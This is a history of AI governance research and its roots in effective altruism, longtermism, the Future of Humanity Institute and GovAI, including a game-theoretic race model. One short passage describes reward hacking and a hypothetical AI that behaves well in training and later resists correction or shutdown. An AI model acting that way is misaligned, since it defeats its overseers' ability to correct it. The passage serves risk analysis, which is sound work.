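# How the AI governance research community grew out of effective altruism and longtermism

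## Effective altruism, longtermism and what it means to belong to the AI safety camp

AI governance refers to the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape how artificial intelligence affects society, and to the study of them. Much of the field's research community began among participants in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how time and money can do the most good. Many of these people were also longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. People from that community now work in governments, AI companies and ordinary think tanks. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes how senior Trump administration officials came to attack effective altruism by name as a source of AI "doomerism".

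Supporters and critics of these researchers often describe them as members of a single AI safety camp. People who use the label tend to conflate what the researchers believe, who funds them, what they study and what they call themselves.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

*Effective Altruism*, an encyclopedia entry by MacAskill and Pummer (2020), defines effective altruism as the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and then trying to do it without breaking moral constraints such as those against lying and stealing. They reject the common view that it is just utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right only if no available act would produce more well-being. A utilitarian makes a claim about what everybody ought to do, whereas a person can take up the project without making any such claim. MacAskill co-founded the movement, and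 the definition is broad. Several familiar objections, such as that morality permits people to do less than the most good, don't apply to a project defined this way.

Effective altruism's working assumptions are that doing good means promoting well-being, and that everyone's well-being counts equally, whatever their nationality or relation to the giver. So effective altruists try to choose between causes by how much good a given sum will do. MacAskill and Pummer cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which put the cost of preventing one death from malaria with bednets at around $3,500, when the US government typically valued a life at about $9.5 million. Comparing causes this way can lead a donor from bednets to factory farming, and then to engineered pandemics or AI. Effective altruism leaves open how much possible future people count and how to weigh small chances of enormous outcomes, so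 an effective altruist need not be a longtermist.

MacAskill and Pummer treat being an effective altruist as a matter of degree, like being a fast runner. It doesn't require belonging to a group, attending meetings, making pledges or using the label. They add that most effective altruists would leave the movement if they thought membership kept them from doing good, and would carry on "in some perhaps less overt form". It is therefore risky to infer from people's affiliations whether they hold effective altruist convictions.

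Longtermism has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version is the definition above, with its "key moral priority", which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) adopt in *Essays on Longtermism* as a rough statement of the view. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the strong version in *The case for strong longtermism*. As Thornley explains in the *Summary* of their paper, strong longtermism holds that what people do now matters above all for its effects on the far future. Someone who gives serious weight to the far future, but also to much else, can accept the modest version and reject the strong one.

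An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), described outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. On his account, a conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could recover. The concept's boundaries are still unclear, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) sets out rival definitions. They differ over whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value, and over whether to judge it by what actually follows or by what one could expect beforehand.

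### From future people to AI policy

The argument that led longtermists to AI governance has four steps.

1. Future people matter. A harm is no less bad because it falls on somebody who lives in a thousand years.
2. There may be very many of them. Recorded history covers some 5,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill point out that if humans merely last as long as a typical mammalian species they have over 200,000 years to go, and that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. MacAskill and Pummer reckon that the planet could hold about 10<sup>16</sup> people over that billion years.
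3. Advanced AI could end those people's prospects, or fix them for good. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, sketch one route. Developers train AI systems by rewarding them, and the systems keep finding ways to earn the reward that nobody intended: one program paused Tetris forever so as not to lose. A far more capable system might learn that being switched off is a poor way to reach its goal, behave well in training, and resist correction once it could.
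4. Institutions will shape how AI arrives. Companies and states that race each other may cut corners. There is also a winner's curse, since, other things being equal, the developer most likely to deploy a dangerous system is the one who most underestimates the danger. Laws, company rules and treaties could change those incentives.

For a longtermist, then, work on those institutions may be among the most valuable work there is. Longtermist AI governance is the part of the field that people pursue out of concern for AI's very long-term effects.

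The argument gets its force from multiplying a huge number of future lives by a small change in the chance of extinction. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake, an action that lowers that chance by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation, far more than any plausible spending on bednets would save. Critics can deny that a person who never comes to exist has lost anything, or distrust any ranking that depends on tiny probabilities. There is also a practical problem, because even if institutions matter enormously, somebody has to know in advance which changes to them would help. Researchers in the field call that knowledge strategic clarity, and by their own account they have had little of it.

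### Doing the work without the philosophy

A person can reject both claims about future people and still have reason to study how governments should handle advanced AI, because an AI disaster could kill people alive now. The claims about AI and institutions are harder to give up. Someone who thinks advanced AI carries no risk of disaster has no reason to spend a career preventing one, though other harms from AI might still lead her to work on governance. Someone who accepts the danger but thinks institutions make no difference would do better to work in a technical laboratory.

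Shulman and Thornley quantify the present-day case. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics, 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war), they calculate a combined risk of about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. A package of measures against all three dangers would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. If it lowered the decade's risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. Even with each life valued at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, the benefit comes to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that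 goes to Americans alive in 2025, so the package is worth its cost even if future generations are not counted.

Work on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion of the spending. By the same calculation, it would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by roughly one part in 65,000.

The calculation is weakest in its inputs. Shulman and Thornley themselves call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and the tenth of a percentage point is their own judgement. Ord also helped to found effective altruism. So the calculation doesn't require longtermist ethics, but it relies on a view of AI risk that longtermists did much to shape. Many machine-learning researchers also see a risk. In a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median researcher in the field gave a 5 per cent probability to AI causing human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe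 disempowerment. The worry has also spread well beyond researchers. Nolan and Forlini report a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and few of them can have reached that view through population ethics.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government acting on strong longtermism would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the living, such as cuts to Social Security and medical care, for tiny reductions in existential risk, and that voters would throw it out. They therefore advise longtermists to press governments for policies that pass ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They give this advice openly, and they also want longtermists to keep making the case for their view in public. But if longtermists follow the advice, it will be hard to tell from a policy paper about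 protecting people now alive whether its author is a longtermist.

### The two camps

"The AI safety camp" is a loose term, usually for researchers and organisations who share a concern about catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. "The AI ethics camp" is a similarly loose term for those who share a concern about present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of labour. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety camp to philosophical work on superintelligence and to effective altruism, and the ethics camp to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Ethics researchers regularly complain that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already hurts, while safety researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague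 for engineers to implement.

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the divide. They took 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled them by counting safety and ethics keywords, and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within a camp, but also that 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers were "mixed", with keywords from both lists. The 83.1 per cent appears to exclude every collaboration with a mixed author, since the study's other percentages (73.5 for safety researchers, 68.2 for ethics researchers) fit it exactly on that assumption. If so, people who keep wholly to one side seldom write with people who keep wholly to the other, but about half of the regular authors belong to neither group. Keyword counts are also a crude measure, and conference proceedings omit the reports in which think tanks publish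 much of their governance research.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that, in practice, the field uses "AI safety" to mean work on catastrophic risks, a usage they call the Catastrophic Conception. They quote a study of the field that describes its members as interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events, an influential research agenda that emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks", and an online forum for alignment researchers whose founders explained its purpose by citing the danger of misaligned AI to civilisation. The more obvious definition, which they call the Safety Conception, is broader. It counts a research project as AI safety if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, so it includes work on biased algorithms or breaches of privacy. Many in the field would agree with this definition if asked.

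Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence is a selection of quotations, which doesn't settle how common the narrow usage is. Their best point is about how researchers frame their results. Two papers could report similar experiments on an existing model, and only one might present the result as a lesson about future, more powerful systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the researchers who add that framing are those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception. A paper can therefore count as "safety" work because of how its introduction frames the results.

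Whether governance research counts as AI safety depends on the definition. Some writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that this Engineering Conception would exclude proposals such as licensing models by the computing power used to train them, because drafting a licence doesn't require engineering methods. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the same proposal belongs to the field if its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want everyone to adopt a broader definition, which covers all work that reduces harm from AI, so that researchers, funders and governments weigh that work on its merits. A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could answer that fields are allowed to specialise. This narrower definition is the common one, and this report uses "AI safety camp" in that sense from here on.

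### Four tests of identification

There are four tests of whether a person or an organisation belongs to a camp: whether they share its beliefs, its money and people, its subjects, or its name. They can gain or lose any of these separately.

1. Stated beliefs. A researcher passes by saying on the record that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction, and by giving this as a reason for the work. Agreement with longtermism is not necessary. The difficulty is that people fit their reasons to their audience.
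2. Money and personnel. An organisation passes if its grants come largely from funders who aim to reduce existential risk, or if its staff come largely from other organisations in that network. Outsiders can check this more easily than anything else, and they can easily read too much into it, because a funder may back somebody who disagrees with the funder's philosophy.
3. Subjects of research. Work on the loss of human control over AI, on dangerous capabilities or on the oversight of the most powerful models passes. A study of bias in hiring software does not. Many topics fall between, and the two similar experiments with different introductions show how much can turn on presentation.
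4. Self-description. What counts is the name on the door: the mission statement, the job title, the words "AI safety" or their absence. Nothing is cheaper to change. The vocabulary is unstable in any case, as LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* makes plain with its 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI.

Being an effective altruist is separate from all four. An effective altruist might spend her career fighting malaria, and a machine-learning professor could come to fear human extinction from AI without having heard of the movement.

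A researcher can belong to the AI safety camp by her funding, route into the field and research subject, but not by her stated beliefs or self-description. Marta Lindqvist, an invented example, works at a think tank in Brussels, where she studies how inspectors could verify that a data centre is not secretly training a model above an agreed size. A foundation that exists to reduce existential risk pays her salary, and she entered the field through a fellowship it funds. But she thinks AI catastrophe is too remote to plan for. She wants inspections because she expects governments to sign agreements on computing power for commercial reasons and then cheat on them. She calls herself an arms-control specialist and would be puzzled to see her name on a list of AI safety researchers.

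A journalist who tracks grants would count an AI governance researcher as part of the AI safety camp because of who funds her, while a colleague who knows what worries her about AI would not. If a government ministry took over her salary, the journalist would have less reason to count her, even if her research stayed the same.

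## From the philosophy of existential risk to questions of AI policy, 2005 to 2016

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, began working on AI policy only after several years on other subjects. Nick Bostrom, who had defined existential risk in 2002, founded it in 2005, initially for three years. James Martin, a technology writer who saw the 21st century as a "make or break century", funded it. *the misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, puts Martin's gift to Oxford that year at more than £70 million, then the largest in the university's history. FHI received a small part of it. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. Sandberg, a long-time member, wrote this history when the institute closed and warns that it is not unbiased.

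Effective altruism did not yet exist as a movement, and little of FHI's early income came from it. By Sandberg's figures, about 60 per cent of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20 per cent from private donors and 20 per cent from Amlin, a reinsurance company. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. FHI's first large project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that the researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI was one of several topics at their 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. In 2008, FHI met the tests of identification with the AI safety camp almost entirely through its members' beliefs.

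### Politics in Bostrom's early papers

Bostrom had been asking political questions since before the institute existed, though seldom about AI. *Existential Risks* closes with a section on policy, which treats reducing existential risk as a global public good: everybody benefits, so somebody has to arrange for everybody to contribute. He argues that national laws would not be enough, because banning a dangerous technology in most countries would add little safety if a less scrupulous country went ahead with it.

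Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology. A laboratory might learn to build machines that can assemble almost anything, including tiny replicators that could destroy the biosphere, with other laboratories close behind. He wanted states to agree on limits and monitoring, put pressure on any country that refused, and use force against it as a last resort. He also proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He wanted to speed up superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human, because it could help with the other dangers. But he also considered it a danger, and placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in his rough ranking of sudden routes to extinction.

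Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Such an agency can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. A singleton can prevent arms races, which independent states may be unable to do. Its great drawback is that if it stagnates or turns cruel, people have nowhere to emigrate, no rival can overtake it, and reformers cannot point to somewhere better. With good enough surveillance, a bad singleton might last for ever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

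### The strategy chapters of *Superintelligence*

AI became FHI's main subject partly because of a book that Bostrom began in 2009. He started writing about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. Early readers saw a manuscript in January 2011 at FHI's first conference on AI, where the speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom's book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* and became a bestseller.

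Much of the book is about what a superintelligent machine might do and how its makers could control it. But in the fifth chapter, Bostrom considers whether the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. If it could, a single laboratory might give rise to a singleton, and it would matter a great deal who owned the laboratory and whom its staff obeyed.

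*Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for an online reading group in March 2015, summarises the fourteenth chapter's argument about races and collaboration. If several projects are close to success and the first to succeed will take most of the reward, each has a reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Collaboration would remove that reason, slow the work down, let the projects share ideas about safety and spread the benefits more evenly. The best time to agree is early, while nobody knows who would gain most from an agreement, but few people at that stage think the matter worth negotiating. For the meantime, Bostrom made the modest proposal of a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. A joint international project might come later, with security so strict that it would be almost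 cut off from the world.

One reader in the group, a software developer, objected that good software comes from small teams who know each other well, and that the international project Bostrom proposed seemed likely to cause delays and bugs. He suggested that one team write the code while outside teams check it. Bostrom had reached his proposal from first principles, and the developer thought Bostrom should have spent more time with people who build such things.

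In a paper of April 2016, Bostrom took up the further question of whether developers should publish their work. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists the paper among the first results of a new centre on AI strategy. Openness can tighten a race, because a laboratory that shares its code helps its rivals catch up. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and about a project's goals. He was warier of openness about source code and scientific results, because if several projects were almost level, none could take a time-consuming precaution without falling behind.

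### A race worked out in numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already turned the worry about races into a small piece of game theory. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has these ingredients:

- The number of teams is *n*.
- Each team has a capability, *c*. Chance sets it separately for each team, and every value between 0 and a ceiling, µ, is equally likely.
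- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, *e*, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- Information comes in three grades: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. That can decide the race if µ is small, but it gains little if µ is large, because skill then decides the outcome.

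Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities, µ and *e* both equal 1, and both teams start at a safety level of 0.8. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by lowering its safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

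The two teams stop cutting corners on safety when the gain from cutting further has fallen to match the loss. That happens at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both teams would have been twice as well off if neither had cut corners, since each would still have won half the time and the AI would always have worked.

The equilibrium safety level without information is µ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety. With five teams instead of two, it drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Each team gains as much as before from a given reduction in safety, but it wins only a fifth of the time, so its own recklessness is less often the cause of the disaster.

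Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and enmity is still 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping to just under 0.3, and it would do so because a 30 per cent chance of success is better than the nothing it gets from losing. To stay ahead, the leader has to drop to 0.2, where the rival could overtake only by giving up all safety. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity (again up to a maximum of 1), so a narrow lead makes the winner more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weakest choose the lowest safety levels. With two teams and enmity at 1, each sets its safety level at half its capability.

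With µ at 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and his co-authors found this surprising and called it an information hazard, Bostrom's term for true information that does harm when it spreads. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on enmity and µ. At half enmity, as the table shows, it is safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves. At full enmity, the two are equally dangerous when µ is 1 or less, and knowing everything is more dangerous when µ is higher.

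More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

The policy advice that follows is to build trust between rivals, encourage teams to merge and steer research towards methods that give reckless teams little advantage. Secrecy about capabilities sometimes helps too, although the paper acknowledges that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

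### What the model leaves out

The model has no government, and nobody can inspect a team, license it, fine it or hold it to a promise. Armstrong and his co-authors mention agreements that might move teams away from the equilibrium, but they don't model how to reach or enforce one. The teams also agree about the danger, because each knows exactly how much risk a given safety level brings. Real developers disagree about that, and the winner's curse depends on such disagreement. The paper lists other simplifications: information could be less precise, enmity could differ from team to team, and a race could unfold over time.

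The result on information also depends heavily on two other assumptions, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race, so that a small lead improves a team's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. Rivals then compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut more corners if they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly guarantees a win. The advice to keep capabilities secret therefore depends on how decisive small leads are in AI races, which nobody has measured.

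Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, went further in comments that *Superintelligence 28* reproduces. He doubted that safety and capability trade off neatly. Customers might reward careful companies, many AI researchers might care about safety for its own sake, and an AI that works closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and prompting better models. He still called the book a must-read for anyone interested in humanity's long-term future in a review (Brundage 2015). A participant in the reading group replied that if incentives already favour safety, nobody needs to do anything, so the cases worth studying are those where incentives don't favour it, though this doesn't show that a race is likely.

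There was doubt inside FHI as well. Kumar mentions an early draft by Toby Ord suggesting that rational competitors might have strong incentives to avoid a race to the precipice. Somebody would have had to study real governments and companies to find out whether they behave like the teams in the model.

### Cambridge, Puerto Rico and the strategy grant

By then other institutes were also working on existential risk. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its first executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator. Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which started in Boston in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark as its president.

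In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which FHI members attended alongside leading AI researchers. The same month it issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", signed by the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gave examples of such research. Dewey was the safety researcher FHI had hired three years earlier. People at FHI were used to sneers when they raised such subjects, but now prominent members of the AI profession had publicly shared their concern. Elon Musk, who said their agreement had moved him, promised $10 million for the research.

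That July the institute announced the winners of its first grants in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Of that money, $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since late 2025), a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. This contribution brought money from effective altruism's own institutions to the study of AI strategy at Oxford.

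The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre led by Bostrom. The universities announced the award as £1 million. The centre appears in the list of awards as the "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence", and the project summary adds "Policy" to the name. By 2016 it was called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre.

The project summary, which Kumar reprints, promised policies for "governments, industry leaders, and others" and a focus on the period when AI systems come to exceed human abilities in most domains. It cited nuclear fission as a warning, because policy on fission had followed the technology. Safety strategies for superintelligence, it argued, would have to come before the technology and might take decades to put in place. The plan seems unusually ambitious for a university research centre, and $1.5 million was not much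 money to carry it out.

### The people missing in 2016

The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* describes the staff the centre hoped to assemble: computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts. FHI already had people of the first three kinds. Kumar lists three early papers from the centre. Two are on strategy and were written by philosophers, Bostrom on openness and Ord on the lessons of the atomic bomb. The third, by Armstrong and others, is a technical paper on how to interrupt an AI system safely. At a workshop on policies for responsible AI development, the researchers classified risks and discussed international governance and surveillance in what Kumar describes as brainstorming exercises.

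A larger venture had the same gap. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based on a proposal that the Cambridge existential-risk centre had developed. The leaders listed by the Future of Life Institute were two philosophers (Price at Cambridge and Bostrom at Oxford) and three computer scientists (Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley).

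Scholars of law and war were also interested in AI, and the 2015 grants funded some work on their subjects. Peter Asaro had a project on legal liability for autonomous machines, and Heather Roff had one on human control of AI-driven weapons. These projects had separate grants, outside the Oxford and Cambridge centre. FHI had a Yale Law School graduate, Carrick Flynn, who had come to Oxford as a volunteer and, as Bostrom later recalled, began with the lowest-level office work.

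Contact with government was limited. Ord and a colleague, Nick Beckstead, contributed a chapter on existential risk to the British government chief scientific adviser's annual report for 2014, and Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015. These were invitations to explain the problem. Few people at the new centre had training that prepared them to advise a civil servant on which law to change, and how.

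Bostrom had begun to look for such people. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, whose first version dates from 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) identify what is unusual about superintelligence as a political problem and derive from it a list of goals for good policy. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, was setting up a research group there with Flynn in 2016 to study the global politics of AI.

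## The Oxford governance programme and its research agenda, 2016 to 2020

Allan Dafoe had followed AI for years before he worked on it. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he recalls a graph in a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that extended the growth of computing power until one machine could match an insect, then a person, then all of humanity. Dafoe thought the comparison crude, but it convinced him that very powerful computers would arrive within a century. He began a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell, found that the department had other interests, and became a political scientist who studied war and peace between great powers. When he talked about AI with friends, he used to tell them not to worry yet, because machines still lost to people at Go.

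In 2016 DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, a program that beat professional Go players. Dafoe had planned to work on AI once he had tenure, but he decided not to wait and contacted Nick Bostrom at FHI. He says he had been interested in war partly because of its bearing on existential risk, though he didn't yet know the term. So he already shared a central worry of the people at FHI, and he had training in politics, which most of them lacked.

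### From Yale to Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) traces its history to the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which began at Yale in 2016. The Governance of AI Program followed at FHI in 2017, and the Centre succeeded it in 2018. The Centre remained part of FHI until it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Members seem to have used the names loosely, since Dafoe's research agenda of August 2018 has "Centre" on its title page and "Program" in its first footnote.

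By the time of the interview, the group had almost a dozen people. In a University of Oxford profile, Dafoe lists political scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers among them. Carrick Flynn, the Yale-trained lawyer, worked there from the start. Baobao Zhang, a doctoral student in political science at Yale, studied public opinion. Jeffrey Ding wrote about China's AI strategy, Ben Garfinkel about how new forms of cryptography might affect political institutions, and Cullen O'Keefe about how companies could bind themselves to share their profits.

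Recruiting was haphazard. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that newcomers should read what they could, find a problem that suited them and email somebody, perhaps Flynn. Almost all the political scientists he spoke to thought the subject important, but parts of their discipline prize experiments and statistics, and researchers can't run experiments on future events. At a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, several people remarked that AI strategy, as they then called the subject, was where technical AI safety had been two years earlier.

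When GovAI described itself on its survey website in January 2019, it put transformative AI first, meaning systems whose long-term impact "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". It then added "more immediate policy issues", such as malicious use and China's AI strategy. By then, its researchers had spoken at events involving the German foreign office, the European Commission, the House of Lords and the US Congress.

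### The 2018 research agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out what such a group should study. The agenda defines its field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, and divides it into three clusters of questions: the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. Dafoe compares the task to building a city, which needs people who know the price and strength of steel, people who deal with developers and residents who want different things, and people who draw the master plan. The division dates from his time at Yale, and an early version appears in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the announcement of a talk he gave at Stanford.

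The technical landscape covers what AI systems might be able to do, how soon, and how hard it will be to make them safe. Dafoe first asks whether many abilities will arrive together, because if they do, there is little point in working out which will come first. One route to a sudden jump is an "overhang", a stock of something useful that can't be used until a breakthrough is made. For example, if only an algorithm were missing, people could run it on existing computers as soon as it was found. He also wants researchers to measure the inputs to AI, such as computing power, talent and data, and to make forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong.

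On safety, Dafoe calls for research into the "safety production function", meaning how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, time or talent. If preventing a catastrophe adds only 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of a system, developers might manage with modest effort. If it more than doubles the cost and a test launch is impossible, governments might need drastic measures. Dafoe treats the exchange rate between safety and speed as a research question, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had assumed one in their race model.

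The politics cluster covers topics from domestic affairs to war. On domestic politics, Dafoe asks whether surveillance and autonomous weapons will help dictators, who have so far depended on soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. He also asks how voters will respond to unemployment and inequality, and warns that public opinion can shift without leaders directing it. For example, the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade Americans that Sputnik, the Soviet satellite, was unimportant, but within months the public reaction had reshaped US technology policy. On international politics, he asks whether a few firms will capture most of the profits and whether governments will respond by protecting national champions.

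Dafoe considers the questions about international security potentially the most important. He asks when a state would take control of AI research, and whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, citing an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the rivals are far apart. He also describes four kinds of international agency that might end a race. The weakest would only set safety standards. The second would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, the third would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would own and develop the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

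Talk of a race can itself do harm, because a state that merely believes its rival is racing has reason to race too. Dafoe's example in the interview is Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Newspapers everywhere reported it and national security analysts took it seriously, though Putin had apparently said it off the cuff while commenting on schoolchildren's science projects.

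Ideal governance concerns what people would build if they could cooperate. It covers values that different groups share, institutions that could serve them, and a vision attractive enough to make cooperation seem worthwhile. The hardest problem is a conflict between security and autonomy. Preventing a disaster may require central control over AI development or the power to watch every AI project and shut it down, and a tyrant would want the same powers. Bostrom's idea of a singleton had raised the same problem. Dafoe offers elections, independent courts and divided powers as the known safeguards, and concedes that ideal governance is the least developed of his three research clusters. He later added a fourth, on policy, which slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) describe as translating long-term goals into near-term actions.

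Longtermist assumptions shape which questions the agenda includes and why they matter. Dafoe says in the preface that he focuses on extreme risks because he is writing for people who prioritise extreme stakes, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". He advises researchers to pick problems that are important, tractable and neglected, the criteria effective altruists use to choose between causes. He justifies including inequality and surveillance partly by their bearing on the long-term future of democracy and on the character of the American and Chinese governments. Few people other than longtermists would worry about one of his four sources of catastrophe, "value erosion", a slow process in which competitors repeatedly give up what they care about to stay competitive, until little of value is left.

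Most of the agenda's questions can be studied without any view about people in the distant future. A scholar of arms control could work on inspections, for example, or an economist on monopoly. Dafoe also defined "transformative" AI more broadly than Open Philanthropy had. The grantmaker meant AI that would bring about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, whereas Dafoe included any radical change in welfare, wealth or power. He explained that a broader concept would let his colleagues join the wider debate about AI, but might distract them from the largest effects.

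### Malicious use

The group's first widely read publication, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), came out six months before the agenda. It examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm within about five years. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, with experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It had 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*).

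Seven of the 26 authors gave FHI as an affiliation, and four came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Three worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and one at Open Philanthropy. Few of the other eleven had any stake in longtermism. This group included two employees of the cybersecurity company Endgame, two analysts from the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank), a technologist from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and academics in law, politics and computer science.

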